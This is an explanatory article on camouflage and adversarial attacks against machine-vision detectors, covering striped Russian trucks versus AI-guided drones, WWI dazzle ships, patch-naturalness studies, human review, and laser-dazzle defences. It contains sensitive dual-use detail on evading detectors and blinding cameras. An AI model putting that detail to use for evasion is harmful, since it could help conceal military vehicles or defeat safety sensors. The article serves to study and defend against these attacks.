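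Ukraine was then attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. According to the American broadcaster RFE/RL, its drones included the US-made Hornet, which reportedly costs 6,000 dollars. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, relaying a report in The Telegraph, puts the price at about 4,600 dollars and adds that the Hornet's software was trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian military equipment. An operator chooses a target, which the software may have flagged, and the drone flies into it by itself. One person could therefore supervise several drones at once.

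If the software doesn't flag a truck, an operator with several video feeds may never look at it. Newdick thinks the painters were probably counting on the paint to work during this search phase. According to a social-media post that helped spread the pictures, the paint was intended to disrupt the drone's final approach. It seems less likely to work then, because the operator has already chosen the truck, and software may find bold stripes easier to follow than plain green.

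Two experts told RFE/RL that the idea could work. A detector for Russian trucks has probably learned to detect forest green and the letter Z that marks many vehicles in the invasion. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, said the stripes would certainly affect the detector's performance if its training images included no striped trucks.

De Cubber also explained that a military detector has to be narrow, so that one trained to find military buses doesn't report school buses as well. This makes the paint more likely to work, because a detector that accepts only close matches will reject a truck that looks odd. The operators could lower the confidence threshold, but Ukraine's targets share the roads with civilian traffic, and a false detection could kill a civilian driver.

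Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin also thought the paint might work better than many people realised, because it makes the trucks look unlike the examples a detector was trained on. Both men were reasoning from how detectors learn, and neither reported a test on a striped truck.

### What dazzle paint did for ships

The trucks resemble the ships that Britain's Royal Navy painted from 1917 with designs by the artist Norman Wilkinson. Wilkinson had a different purpose, which was to make German submarine commanders misjudge a ship's course, speed and distance. A commander had to estimate these through a periscope, then aim a torpedo at where the ship would be when the torpedo arrived. Fast Company (2026) reports that Wilkinson painted false bow waves on hulls and contradictory shapes on funnels.

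A ship travelling at 12 knots covers about 370 metres in a minute. Suppose it is moving straight across the commander's view, but the paint makes him think it is angling away from him at 45 degrees. He expects it to move only about 260 metres sideways in that minute and aims accordingly. A torpedo that takes a minute to arrive then passes about 110 metres behind the middle of the ship, far enough to miss a ship 120 metres long.

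A drone doesn't depend on one such estimate, because it can take new pictures throughout its approach and correct its steering. Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* summarises a similar objection to the striped trucks from the Ukrainian site Defense Express, which argued that machine vision doesn't use the measurements of distance and movement that dazzle paint was designed to upset. This is a good reason not to cite the ships as evidence that the stripes work on trucks, but they could still work as the experts suggest, by making a truck unfamiliar.

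It is also unclear how well the paint protected ships. Fast Company gives these figures, which it attributes to an Admiralty analysis of 1918:

| | With dazzle paint | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Voyages on which the ship came under attack | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Torpedoed ships that sank | 43% | 54% |
| Torpedoed ships hit amidships | 41% | 52% |

The painted ships came under attack more often but survived more of the hits. If attacks on both groups were equally likely to hit, a painted ship was about as likely to sink on a given voyage as an unpainted one. The lower share of hits amidships fits the idea that commanders had trouble aiming. But the figures don't show whether the ships in the two groups were similar in size, route and escort, any of which could explain the differences.

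Fast Company finds a clearer benefit in American figures from the analyst Harold Van Buskirk. Between March and November 1918, 78 uncamouflaged merchant ships over 2,500 tons were sunk, compared with 18 camouflaged ones. These figures mean little without knowing how many voyages each group made. If the uncamouflaged ships made a little over four times as many, the camouflage made no difference.

### Thermal cameras, human pilots and retraining

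Stripes don't cool a truck's engine, so they do little against a thermal imager. According to Vesti.bg, Defense Express wrote that an operator with a thermal camera might not notice the paint. Fast Company slightly overstates the point by calling a striped truck thermally identical to any other. Dark paint warms up more than white paint in sunshine, so the stripes may show faintly in a thermal image by day, though they are unlikely to hide a hot engine.

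This objection applies only to drones with a thermal camera. A comment in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, adds that much depends on how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal images and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

Human pilots are a bigger problem for the painters. Black and white stripes stand out against fields and woods, so Newdick argues that the pattern makes sense only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike.

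Whether the stripes are worth the risk depends on how many drones search without a person watching. Suppose software working alone finds 80 per cent of plain trucks but only 40 per cent of striped ones, while a person watching the video spots 30 per cent of plain trucks and 60 per cent of striped ones. If one drone in five searches alone, the stripes raise a truck's risk of discovery from 40 to 56 per cent. With these invented figures, the stripes would help only if more than about 43 per cent of drones searched alone. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's group at the Radionavigation Laboratory, noted in July that people still flew the drones on the battlefield, but expected AI to take over more of the work. The paint could therefore become more useful as the number of drones grows.

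The third objection is that developers can retrain the detector. Humphreys told RFE/RL that this would take thousands of images of vehicles in dazzle paint, and that the Russians could then change the pattern, so developers would have to retrain it again. Newdick notes that footage from real attacks and training in simulation can speed up the work. Developers could also teach the detector to look for the stripes, which would identify a truck as Russian because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

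The Russians can paint a new pattern on a truck in a few hours, while the developers have to collect and label pictures. Moore had warned that programmers could spend too much time on computer vision for very little gain, since a new pattern might always follow. But the Russians have to repaint every truck, while one software update can serve a whole fleet of drones.

Developers might escape the cycle by training the detector on digital trucks rendered in thousands of random patterns, so that it learns to ignore paint and rely on shape. But colour and markings help to distinguish an army truck from a civilian one of the same model, so a detector that ignored them would probably flag more civilian trucks.

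RFE/RL suggested that the Russians might already be varying their patterns, because pictures of the swirling design appeared after those of the zebra stripes. But Newdick's article of 1 June already showed both, so the swirls may just have been another unit's idea.

### Evidence from the field

Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint would in no way stop his forces from burning the trucks, according to United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and he was speaking on army television, where he was unlikely to admit that the paint worked. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that the Russians kept testing new camouflage and that Ukraine kept adapting, but declined to give details.

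Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether the stripes protect trucks. Videos of burning striped trucks would show only that the paint sometimes fails. When software misses a truck, there is no strike to film, and often nobody knows the truck was there. A fair comparison would require knowing how many striped and plain trucks were on the same roads, what type of drone flew over them, and whether a person or software was searching.

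In June, people in occupied Crimea noticed a Russian army Ural truck disguised as a civilian tipper, with a blue cab, an orange body and extra metal parts. UNIAN's *И "зебра" не помогает*, citing Defense Express, reports that the driver wore civilian clothes and that only the black number plate identified the truck as military. The disguise imitates a vehicle that both software and a human pilot should spare, rather than relying on unfamiliarity, so it can deceive both. Defense Express says it breaks international humanitarian law. It also endangers the drivers of real tipper trucks. TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір* later reported more army trucks painted orange, though nobody has confirmed why.

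Russian troops also set up dummy soldiers with mock machine guns along the supply roads, apparently to draw drones away from real targets. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) says there is no reliable data on whether this works.

Dazzle paint has returned to ships. A Russian cargo vessel appeared in Istanbul with geometric shapes on its hull, which UNIAN's *Росія почала наносити на судна "безглуздий" деформуючий камуфляж (фото)* describes as another attempt to confuse AI-guided drones. Photographs taken in August at Kronstadt, near St Petersburg, show small warships painted to look like waterfront houses with windows. Centrum.cz's *Ruská Baltská flotila maskuje lodě jako „domy s okny“* (2026) reports that others have zebra stripes, and that nobody has verified the effect in combat.

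The naval analyst H. I. Sutton, quoted in Kiến Thức, thinks the paint on the Kronstadt ships is meant to fool people as well as software. Drone operators often have only low-resolution video, in which a hull with painted windows might pass for part of the harbour.

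## Why people notice what the machine misses, and when that helps

Painted windows may deceive a drone's pilot as well as its software, but most disguises fool only software. Having a person check the software's results can therefore help, though how much depends on what the person sees and when.

### Why disguises stand out

A patch covers only part of a picture, so it has to change that part a lot. In the simple model with 10,000 pixels, moving every pixel by two grey levels lowered the score by 20. An attacker who controls only 400 pixels has to move each by 50 levels to get the same result, which most people would notice. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) give essentially this explanation for why most patches are eye-catching.

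Making the patch smaller doesn't solve the problem. In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022) tried to hide every object in one street photograph from the detector YOLOv3, including objects that the patch didn't touch. The photograph was 416 pixels wide and high. A patch 100 pixels wide hid everything after 7,000 rounds of calculation. A patch 80 pixels wide did too, but only when the program changed it in much larger steps. With a patch 60 pixels wide, about 2 per cent of the picture, the detector still found one object after 100,000 rounds.

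These patches existed only in the image file. A printed pattern needs coarse shapes and strong contrast to survive printing and distance, and these are also what people notice most easily.

The calculation also doesn't measure how natural a patch looks to people unless the researchers add a way to do so. The program keeps any change that lowers the detector's score, whether the result looks like a flower or television static. Lin's team therefore started with Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text descriptions, and steered it towards natural-looking pictures that also lowered the detector's score. They then asked 114 people whether patches made by different methods looked natural.

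The table shows the answers alongside results from a test of the patches on nine detectors. The test figures are percentages of each detector's results on unaltered pictures, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Patch | People who judged it natural | Average detector performance left |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' pattern | 2.63% | 20% |
| A 2021 method by Hu and colleagues | 14.03% | 37% |
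| Lin and colleagues, computed against one detector | 69.29% | 38–55% |
| Real photograph | 99.99% | – |

Thys's pattern, the most conspicuous in the table, is also the strongest attack, lowering the detectors' performance to 20 per cent. A patch that Lin's team computed against all the detectors at once lowered it to 32 per cent. Part of the effect doesn't come from the computation, because a generated picture that nobody had optimised already lowered performance to 66 per cent.

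The naturalness scores are less precise than they look. The first three match 3, 16 and 79 votes out of 114, so each may come from one vote per person, and 99.99 per cent presumably means that everybody agreed. People also judged the patches as separate pictures, and a picture of a dog may look natural on a screen or a T-shirt but very odd on the side of an army truck.

Pavlitskaya's team found a smaller trade-off between looking natural and fooling the detector. Flower patches made with a generator already trained on real pictures performed about as well as ordinary noisy ones. When the team trained the generator and the patch together, the flowers looked realistic but hid fewer objects. They worked with one detector and mostly one photograph, so Lin's comparison is the better guide to the usual trade-off.

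### Shape, texture and small details

A popular explanation for the difference between people and machines is that people recognise objects by shape and vision models by texture. If so, a new coat of paint would confuse a model but not a person. The idea comes largely from a 2019 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, who made pictures combining one object's shape with another's texture, such as an aeroplane with the surface of a clock. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), people go by shape about 95 per cent of the time in this test. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, goes by texture in 70 to 80 per cent of trials.

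Later researchers have found serious faults in the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave the models more texture than shape to go on. The human participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the pictures are hard for anybody to recognise. The usual score counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture, so a model that gets the shape right 8 per cent of the time and the texture 2 per cent receives the same score as one that gets them right 80 and 20 per cent of the time. When a group of standard models could choose from all the classes they were trained on, they named the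 correct shape in only 4 per cent of cases and the correct texture in 21 per cent, so most of their answers matched neither.

Kim's team built a new test from clearer pictures, in which shape and texture appear separately. ResNet-50 scored 0.77 for texture bias on the old pictures, where 0.5 means no bias, and 0.49 on the new ones. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of models trained on far more images, were biased toward shape.

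Burgert's team instead removed one kind of information at a time. They showed 20 people photographs of 16 kinds of object, each for a fifth of a second, and gave the same photographs to 12 models. To remove texture, they smoothed the surfaces but kept most of the edges. To disrupt shape, they cut the picture into tiles and shuffled them. Nine large tiles destroy the overall outline, while 36 small ones also break up parts such as a wheel or an ear. The table shows what share of their normal accuracy people and some of the models kept.

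| | Texture smoothed | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost some accuracy when images had no texture, but far more when their small shapes were broken up. CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, came very close to the human results. The comparison slightly favors the models because the researchers mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 already classified confidently.

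The texture explanation is therefore too simple. Stripes and computed patterns change the surface, but they also add false edges and break up real ones, which disrupts the small shapes the older model depended on. Newer models depend less on these small shapes, though not all researchers agree that texture has lost its importance. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) still found that standard models relied more on texture than on shape, while models trained with the help of language shifted towards shape. The study used mixed pictures of the kind that Kim's team criticises, from a collection of small images.

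A computed pattern may still fool a model that resembles people in these tests. Kim's team examined 12 models trained to resist small computed changes and found that this training had no significant effect on how much they relied on shape rather than texture, so resisting an attack and relying on shape seem to be separate abilities.

Texture may matter more in images taken from above. Burgert's team trained ResNet-50 models on aerial and satellite images, and smoothing the texture harmed these models much more than those trained on ordinary photographs. This could make paint more effective against drones, but a detector for trucks may not behave the same way, because many of the classes in those collections are types of land, such as fields and residential areas, which differ mainly in their surface.

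People also use what they know about the scene. If something the size of a truck drives along a road and stops at a gate, a reviewer will take it for a truck whatever its colour. A detector that processes each frame separately has no information about the movement, a gap like the one the Marines exploited with their cardboard box.

### Testing whether people notice

Researchers often describe their disguises as natural or inconspicuous without testing the claim on people. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks and found such claims in 20 of the papers. Eleven of the 20 reported no experiment to support the claim. Only five had tested it with people, each using a different method.

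Li's team then ran a common test, called PAN. They used a driving simulator to produce 2,688 pictures of cars, varying the angle, distance, light and background. Some cars were plain, some had harmless painted designs and some had one of five published attacks. While a device tracked their eyes, 126 people looked at pictures for 2.5 seconds each and then rated how natural each one was from 1 to 5. At least ten people rated each picture.

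Plain cars scored 3.93 on average, presumably because even an unaltered car in a simulator looks a little artificial. The most natural of the five attacks scored 2.77. Two of the others had been presented in their papers as more natural than earlier work. Three of the attacks take their pattern from an ordinary picture. Swapping that picture for one of a cat, the most natural choice, raised their scores by 5 to 8 per cent, which still left them no higher than 3.0.

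Viewing conditions mattered more than the choice of picture. Attacks looked more natural from further away, from a level viewpoint and in brighter light, and the best conditions raised the naturalness score by up to 35 per cent. Conditions could also reverse a ranking. The UPC attack looked more natural than the AdvCam attack overall, but less natural at 10 metres. A researcher who tests a disguise from only one position, whether on people or on a detector, can therefore get a flattering result by luck.

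People looked more at the car, and their eyes wandered less, in the pictures they rated as unnatural. Li and colleagues found no sign that people looked at DAS, an attack meant to escape human attention, differently from the other attacks.

These ratings show that none of the five patterns let a car pass for an ordinary one, but not how often a passer-by would become suspicious. The raters knew they had to judge how natural each car looked, while somebody crossing a street has other things to think about. A car can also look odd for harmless reasons, such as advertising.

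*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) reports a much more favourable result for attackers. Its program chooses a part of the picture that affects the model's output but is busy enough to hide changes from the eye. It makes the existing pixels lighter or darker without changing their basic colour, and avoids large changes in smooth areas, where people notice them most. The resulting patch covers 14 per cent of the picture but is very hard to find in the published examples.

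The researchers showed 28 people pairs of pictures, one altered and one clean, and asked whether the left, the right, both or neither had been altered. The viewers picked out the IAP picture 4.2 per cent of the time. The researchers also adapted an older method to change only a patch of the picture, by at most 16 grey levels, and the viewers spotted those pictures 94.5 per cent of the time. Researchers in the ballot study had judged changes of the same size to be imperceptible on paper, so where a change falls in the picture evidently matters as much as its size.

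All 28 viewers had a background in machine learning, and most knew about attacks of this kind. They also had the clean picture next to the altered one, which no guard has. Both facts make the low figure more impressive. But the viewers were free to answer that both pictures looked clean. If they had been forced to choose one, guessing would have been right half the time, and only a result close to half would show that they couldn't tell the pictures apart.

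The larger limitation is that the 4.2 per cent figure applies only to image files. The program computes each patch for one particular picture, while a printed patch has to blend in with a real surface in whatever light there is. Dutta and Zhang report that printed patches misled the model about 70 per cent of the time, but the viewers judged only the digital pictures. IAP shows that a patch can be both strong and nearly invisible when the attacker controls the pixels, but leaves open whether a printed patch can be both.

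In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out to design clothing that deceives "both deep neural networks and human observers" when a drone views the wearer from above. Their program, published in June, shifts the fabric's colours towards common military ones, such as jungle green and desert yellow, and keeps the pattern's contrast moderate. In simulation, the clothing hid people 93 per cent of the time from the detector used to design the pattern. The team also printed a shirt and trousers and used a drone to film somebody wearing them.

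According to the paper's summary, the method reduces "human detection rates", which could mean either how often people spot the wearer or how often software detects humans. The researchers measured only detection by software and report no test in which people looked for the wearer. Their evidence for a natural look is a colour similarity score, which was 75 per cent with the part of the calculation that favours natural patterns and 64 per cent without it.

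The program is instructed to match colours, so a higher score is hardly surprising. The score also leaves out the wearer's outline, shadow and movement, any of which can reveal a person. The clothing may well be harder to see than a garish patch, but VFACamou does not measure how much harder.

### The onlooker and the reviewer

Whether a person notices an attack also depends on where they are. The same attack can be invisible to an onlooker and obvious to a reviewer, or the other way round.

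| Attack | What an onlooker notices | What a reviewer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern or stripes | The pattern | The pattern, unless distance blurs it |
| Infrared lamp or laser | Usually nothing | Glare or a bright patch, if the camera records infrared |
| Lamp that flickers too fast for the eye | Steady light | Stripes, if the camera has a rolling shutter |
| Visible laser aimed at the lens | Little, unless haze or dust shows the beam | A bright spot that may fill the picture |
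| Road sign projected for half a second | Perhaps a flash, perhaps nothing | A sign in about 15 frames |
| False pulses aimed at a LiDAR | Nothing | Odd or missing points in the LiDAR data, but a normal camera picture |
| Altered pixel values in the file | Nothing | Usually nothing |

A guard at the gate is more likely to notice a printed pattern than someone reviewing the recording, where distance and compression can turn the pattern into a grey smudge. The guard can also walk around a truck, listen to its engine and look under its cover. But the reviewer can pause the video, enlarge it and compare it with the previous day's picture.

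Onlookers matter most for disguises that must stay in place, such as stickers on a stop sign, which last only until somebody reports them. A truck that needs to pass one camera has to look normal to people for only a few seconds, and there may be nobody around to see it.

### Will a reviewer catch it?

A person checking the results from an automated camera would usually recognise a disguised truck immediately. This check makes disguises less of a threat only if the reviewer receives the picture, has enough time and detail to recognise the truck, and can act before it has gone. In some cases the reviewer must also understand why the picture looks odd.

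The operator can have somebody check a random sample of the frames in which the detector found nothing. Suppose the reviewer checks 1 per cent of these frames and recognises 95 per cent of the disguised trucks in them. The chance of catching the truck in any one frame is

0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095

or 0.95 per cent. A better reviewer would hardly change this, because even one who never made a mistake would catch only 1 per cent. Checking twice as many frames would double it.

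The truck appears in more than one frame, which improves the odds. If it is in view for five seconds and the detector processes ten frames a second, it appears in 50 frames, and the chance that the reviewer finds it in at least one of them rises to about 38 per cent. But the camera produces 864,000 frames a day, so the reviewer has to look at more than 8,600. At two seconds each, that takes nearly five hours a day for a single camera, almost all of it spent on pictures of an empty road. If the reviewer instead checks 1 per cent of complete video clips, the chance of catching a single visit falls back to 0.95 per cent.

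Random checks are also slow. A reviewer who finds the truck the next morning can't stop it at the gate, but can warn the operator that the detector is missing something. Such checks are therefore better at exposing a disguise used every week than at stopping one used once.

When the picture does reach a reviewer, a short look is often enough. The people in Burgert's experiment correctly named 97 per cent of the unaltered objects after seeing each for a fifth of a second. Those objects were large and clear, whereas a truck on the horizon may fill only a few dozen pixels. The PAN ratings suggest that distance also makes a disguise look less strange. The reviewer may then see a vehicle but miss the pattern on it, which is enough for noticing vehicles but not for telling army trucks from civilian ones.

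People can recognise an object without understanding the disguise. A reviewer who has never heard of adversarial patterns will still see a person behind Thys's cardboard. Even an invisible patch doesn't deceive the reviewer about the object. In one of the IAP tests, the program made classifiers label all sorts of pictures as toasters. Someone who saw "toaster" under a photograph of a dog would know the software was wrong, even without knowing why.

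Understanding matters more when the attacker wants the machine to report something that isn't there. Suppose a car brakes because its software mistakes street art for a stop sign. A reviewer watching the recording sees a painted wall and may blame the braking on a temporary fault. The reviewer is right that there was no stop sign, but the painting stays on the wall and the next car brakes too.

A disguise can also fool the reviewer by imitating something harmless, as the Russian army truck made to look like a civilian tipper was meant to do. Looking at the same picture again might not help.

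The time a person has to correct the machine varies widely. A barrier that stays down until a person approves each vehicle gives the reviewer as long as necessary. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 70 metres in five seconds, so a reviewer in a distant control room can't correct a misread sign before the car reaches it. A person in the driver's seat might be able to, if they are watching the road.

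### Trusting the machine too much

Working with a detector can also make reviewers worse at the job. They may rely too heavily on the machine's advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They may act on a wrong report they would otherwise have questioned, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't report it.

The second error matters more for evasion. Many systems draw a box around each object they find, and a reviewer with a crowded picture and little time will probably look at the boxes first. If the detector marks six people and misses a seventh in a patterned coat, the boxes draw attention away from the seventh person, who might have been easier to find without them.

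None of the three studies that asked people about disguises measured this effect. The raters in PAN, the 114 people who judged patches and the 28 who compared pairs of pictures did not see a detector's result beside the picture, and they knew that some of the pictures might be strange. Their situation was very different from that of a reviewer who has looked at thousands of harmless frames, each with a message that the software found nothing. The 95 per cent in the gate example is therefore probably too high.

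Seeing the detector's output can help a reviewer catch its mistakes. With the dog labelled as a toaster, the mismatch between the label and the picture exposes the error. A reviewer could look at the picture first and the machine's answer afterwards, but this takes longer, and the studies of disguises offer no evidence on how much it would help.

### Decoys and dazzle

A decoy, unlike evasion, is meant to make the machine report something. A dummy soldier beside a road sets off an alarm that sends a picture to a person, who can then reject the alarm. Human review is most useful against decoys because the attack itself brings the evidence to the reviewer.

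But decoys still take up reviewers' time. A reviewer who needs 20 seconds for each alarm can check 180 an hour. If dummies and other false reports push the total to 300 an hour, 120 go unchecked or pile up, and a real soldier may be among them. A reviewer who has rejected 50 dummies in a row may also reject the real soldier who comes next. If the picture is too poor to tell a dummy from a person, the reviewer is no better off than the software. And if a drone attacks whatever its detector finds without human approval, the decoy only has to fool the detector.

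Dazzle is usually obvious to a human reviewer, because a picture with a huge white spot in the middle can't be mistaken for a normal view of the gate. The reviewer can't see the truck behind the spot, but doesn't need to recognise it to send a guard or switch to another camera.

This works only if the dazzled picture reaches someone. A truck detector may find no trucks in a white picture and report nothing, as it does for an empty road. Dazzle can therefore have the same result as evasion unless the system raises an alarm when it loses the image or a person is watching the live video.

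Some kinds of dazzle are also less obvious than a white spot. If a floodlit foreground causes automatic exposure to darken the rest of the picture and hide the truck, the result looks like any other night picture with a bright lamp in it. A reviewer could mistake the Wyze camera's dark frames under FLASH for an ordinary night, although the camera's own lamp coming on would be a reason to look again.

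## Defences and what each one leaves open

A reviewer who notices a white spot in the image can send a guard to check, but nobody can recover the image of a truck from saturated pixels. Protection against dazzle therefore has to start before the light reaches the sensor. Software can do more against false signals and disguises, because the pixels still hold usable values.

### Filters in front of the chip

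A filter against lasers has to be extremely strong. In *Automatic Suppression of Intense Monochromatic Light in Electro-Optical Sensors*, Ritt and Eberle estimated the strength needed for a small colour camera and a 36-milliwatt green laser. With an exposure of 20 milliseconds, the camera's pixels saturate at about 8 microwatts per square centimetre. At any distance up to a kilometre, the centre of the laser's image on the chip would be more than 100,000 times as bright as that. Hand-held lasers of up to one watt were already on sale, and a one-watt laser would need a filter about 28 times as strong.

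A plain grey filter of that strength would stop the laser but also hide the truck, so the filter has to weaken the laser and let the rest of the light through.

A fixed filter blocks laser light by absorbing or reflecting a narrow band of wavelengths. It needs no time to react and can greatly weaken light within its band. This suits a laboratory that knows the wavelength of its own laser. But an attacker can choose another wavelength, and each extra band blocked removes light the camera needs. Visible light spans roughly 300 nanometres of wavelength, so 15 filters that each removed a separate 20-nanometre band would block all of it.

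Fixed filters work best when the camera doesn't need the light they block. Khan and colleagues note that car cameras have filters that block wavelengths above about 700 nanometres, so an attacker with an infrared laser needs far more power. This doesn't protect cameras that lack such a filter or move it aside at night.

An active filter detects the laser and blocks only its light. Ritt and Eberle built one around a chip with 1,024 by 768 tiny mirrors that can each tilt two ways. A grating spreads the light from every point in the scene into a spectrum, which falls across the mirrors. The mirrors normally send all of this light towards the camera, and a second grating recombines the colours. When part of the picture saturates, a controller works out the laser's direction from the position of the spot and estimates its wavelength from the colour of the unsaturated pixels around it. It then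 tilts the mirrors that the laser light hits so that the light misses the camera. The picture loses only one band of colour in one area.

In a field trial, Ritt and Eberle put a laser next to the camera and pointed it at a reflector on a church steeple 412 metres away. The reflected beam washed out the area around the bell. Switching on the filter made the whole scene visible again, though the colours were slightly wrong in a narrow vertical stripe. In *Research on Laser Protection at the Fraunhofer IOSB*, Ritt, Walter and Eberle describe another trial, in which a weak red laser 73 metres away hid much of the middle of the picture. With the filter on, even the person operating the laser was visible.

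The filter weakened the green laser about 63,000-fold, less than the 100,000-fold that the two researchers had estimated was necessary. It also let through only 24 per cent of ordinary light, even when there was no laser. At dusk, the gate camera would need an exposure about four times as long to record the truck equally brightly, which would blur the truck more.

Later laboratory tests used the triangle task described earlier. The camera faced white boards with dark triangles from about five metres away, while lasers of four colours shone through a hole in the middle. The filter helped most with triangles close to the laser. To uncover those further out, the controller had to tilt more mirrors, which removed more colour and contrast and left only a small benefit. The researchers also tried different numbers of mirrors at each light level and kept the best result, but a controller in the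 field would have to choose the number by itself.

The same group built a camera that splits the light into blue, green and red and sends each part to its own chip. When a laser saturates one chip, software builds the picture from the other two. This worked well against single lasers in the laboratory, where the rebuilt pictures scored at least 0.82 out of 1 for similarity to the undazzled picture. But an attacker could use lasers of several colours, and a white lamp would reach all three chips at once.

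Neither design can stop a single short pulse. The mirrors can switch more than 20,000 times a second, but the controller must first find the laser in an image, which takes tens of milliseconds. A damaging pulse may last only a few billionths of a second.

A self-activating limiter is a material that lets ordinary light through but absorbs, scatters or reflects very intense light, so it needs no controller. Vanadium dioxide, for example, becomes reflective at about 68°C, and in one of the institute's tests it let through less than 5 per cent of a strong infrared pulse. These materials react within the pulse, but they need such intense light that they have to sit where a lens focuses the beam. Even there, they usually start working far above the level that dazzles a camera, so Ritt and colleagues recommend them to prevent damage but not dazzle.

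Some limiters protect by being destroyed. The institute put a plastic containing silver particles into a telescopic sight and fired green laser pulses at it. The pulses burned small spots into the plastic, and these spots blocked much of the light. The sight stayed usable, but at the highest pulse energies the light that got through came close to the level at which half of all exposures injure the retina.

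| Filter | Wavelengths covered | Reaction time | Ordinary light lost | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Only its own bands | None | Whatever lies in those bands | Lasers of a known colour |
| Active, with mirrors | Most of the visible range | Tens of milliseconds | About three quarters | Dazzle by continuous lasers |
| Self-activating limiter | Often broad, depending on the material | Within the pulse | Little | Damage by strong pulses |

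Ritt and colleagues concluded in 2014 that a defence against every laser was "still far out of reach". Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory later tested new filters on military cameras. According to *UK's DSTL researching materials to better protect optical sensors against laser attack* (2022), several gave protection across a wide range of laser intensities, even after many exposures. The report doesn't give figures for which wavelengths the filters cover or how much ordinary light they block, so it is hard to tell how much had changed since 2014.

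### Recognising a blind camera

If the light gets past the filter, the system can still limit the harm by detecting that its picture is useless. A truck detector doesn't do this on its own, so a separate program has to check the picture.

The simplest check counts saturated pixels and raises an alarm if, for example, more than a fifth of the picture stays saturated for half a second. This would miss a truck hidden by the floodlit foreground, which affects the automatic exposure without saturating any pixels. The program can also look for a landmark, such as a post on the far side of the road that is always in view. If the post's edges disappear, the camera can no longer record that part of the scene properly. A related check, which Domeke's team proposed against pulsed light, rejects an exposure that differs too much from a recent one.

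The alarm then has to put the machine into a safe state, where it can do little harm while blind. The gate can keep its barrier down and call a guard. This is harder for a car, because stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous, so it needs another sensor to guide it to the side of the road. A drone that uses a camera to hold its position may not be able to hover once the camera is blinded. An attacker who only wants to close the gate or stop the car succeeds when the machine enters its safe state.

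Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (chapter in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, April 2026) tested whether software could recognise a blinding attack on a model car. The car used a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view, to detect obstacles and brake. The researchers shone a wide laser beam into the camera while the car was driving. A small controller recorded when the laser was on, and the car recorded its own data at the same rate, so the researchers could label every sample as normal or attacked. They used a mathematical model of the car's normal behaviour to help choose which data to record.

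They collected 88,976 samples, almost half of them under attack, and trained seven kinds of classifier to distinguish attacked samples from unattacked ones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, performed best overall, classifying 83.8 per cent of the samples correctly. The table compares it with the two classifiers that caught the most attacked samples. The false alarm rates are derived from the published precision and recall.

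| Classifier | Attacked samples caught | Normal samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 89.4% | about 22% |
| Support vector classifier | 91.3% | about 31% |
| Naive Bayes | 92.3% | about 40% |

The random forest raises so many false alarms that a car that stopped at every flagged sample would hardly move. The car could wait for several flagged samples in a row before stopping, but this would help only if false alarms don't also come in long runs, and in a real attack the car would drive blind for longer.

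Tsai and colleagues also report a much better result from a single portion of the data. With a suitable threshold, the random forest missed none of the 13,902 attacked samples in that portion and wrongly flagged 155 of the 3,893 normal ones, or 4 per cent. The researchers say they kept the balance of normal and attacked samples the same in every portion, but 78 per cent of the samples in this one were attacked, compared with 49 per cent of the whole set. The figures in the table are a safer guide because they cover all the data.

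Even those results may be optimistic. If samples recorded moments apart on the same drive ended up in both the training and test data, the test was easier than a new drive would be. The chapter also recommends anomaly detection because it can catch attacks nobody has seen before. But all seven classifiers learned from labelled examples of this laser on this car, so the experiment can't show whether they would recognise a different light source.

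The car also had a fallback, which the researchers tested only against software tampering. They changed the settings of the car's object detector while it was driving. A program that compared the files with a trusted fingerprint detected the change within 0.03 seconds and restored the originals in another 0.002 seconds. The car later stopped correctly at a stop sign. Restoring the software would not help a blinded car, because the clean copy would receive the same spoiled picture.

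### Combining different sensors

The same lamp would probably dazzle a second camera of the same type. Tsai and colleagues point out more generally that extra copies of a sensor help against random faults but not against an attacker who knows that sensor. Different kinds of sensor are more useful, because a green laser doesn't dazzle a thermal imager and stripes painted on a truck don't change its radar echo.

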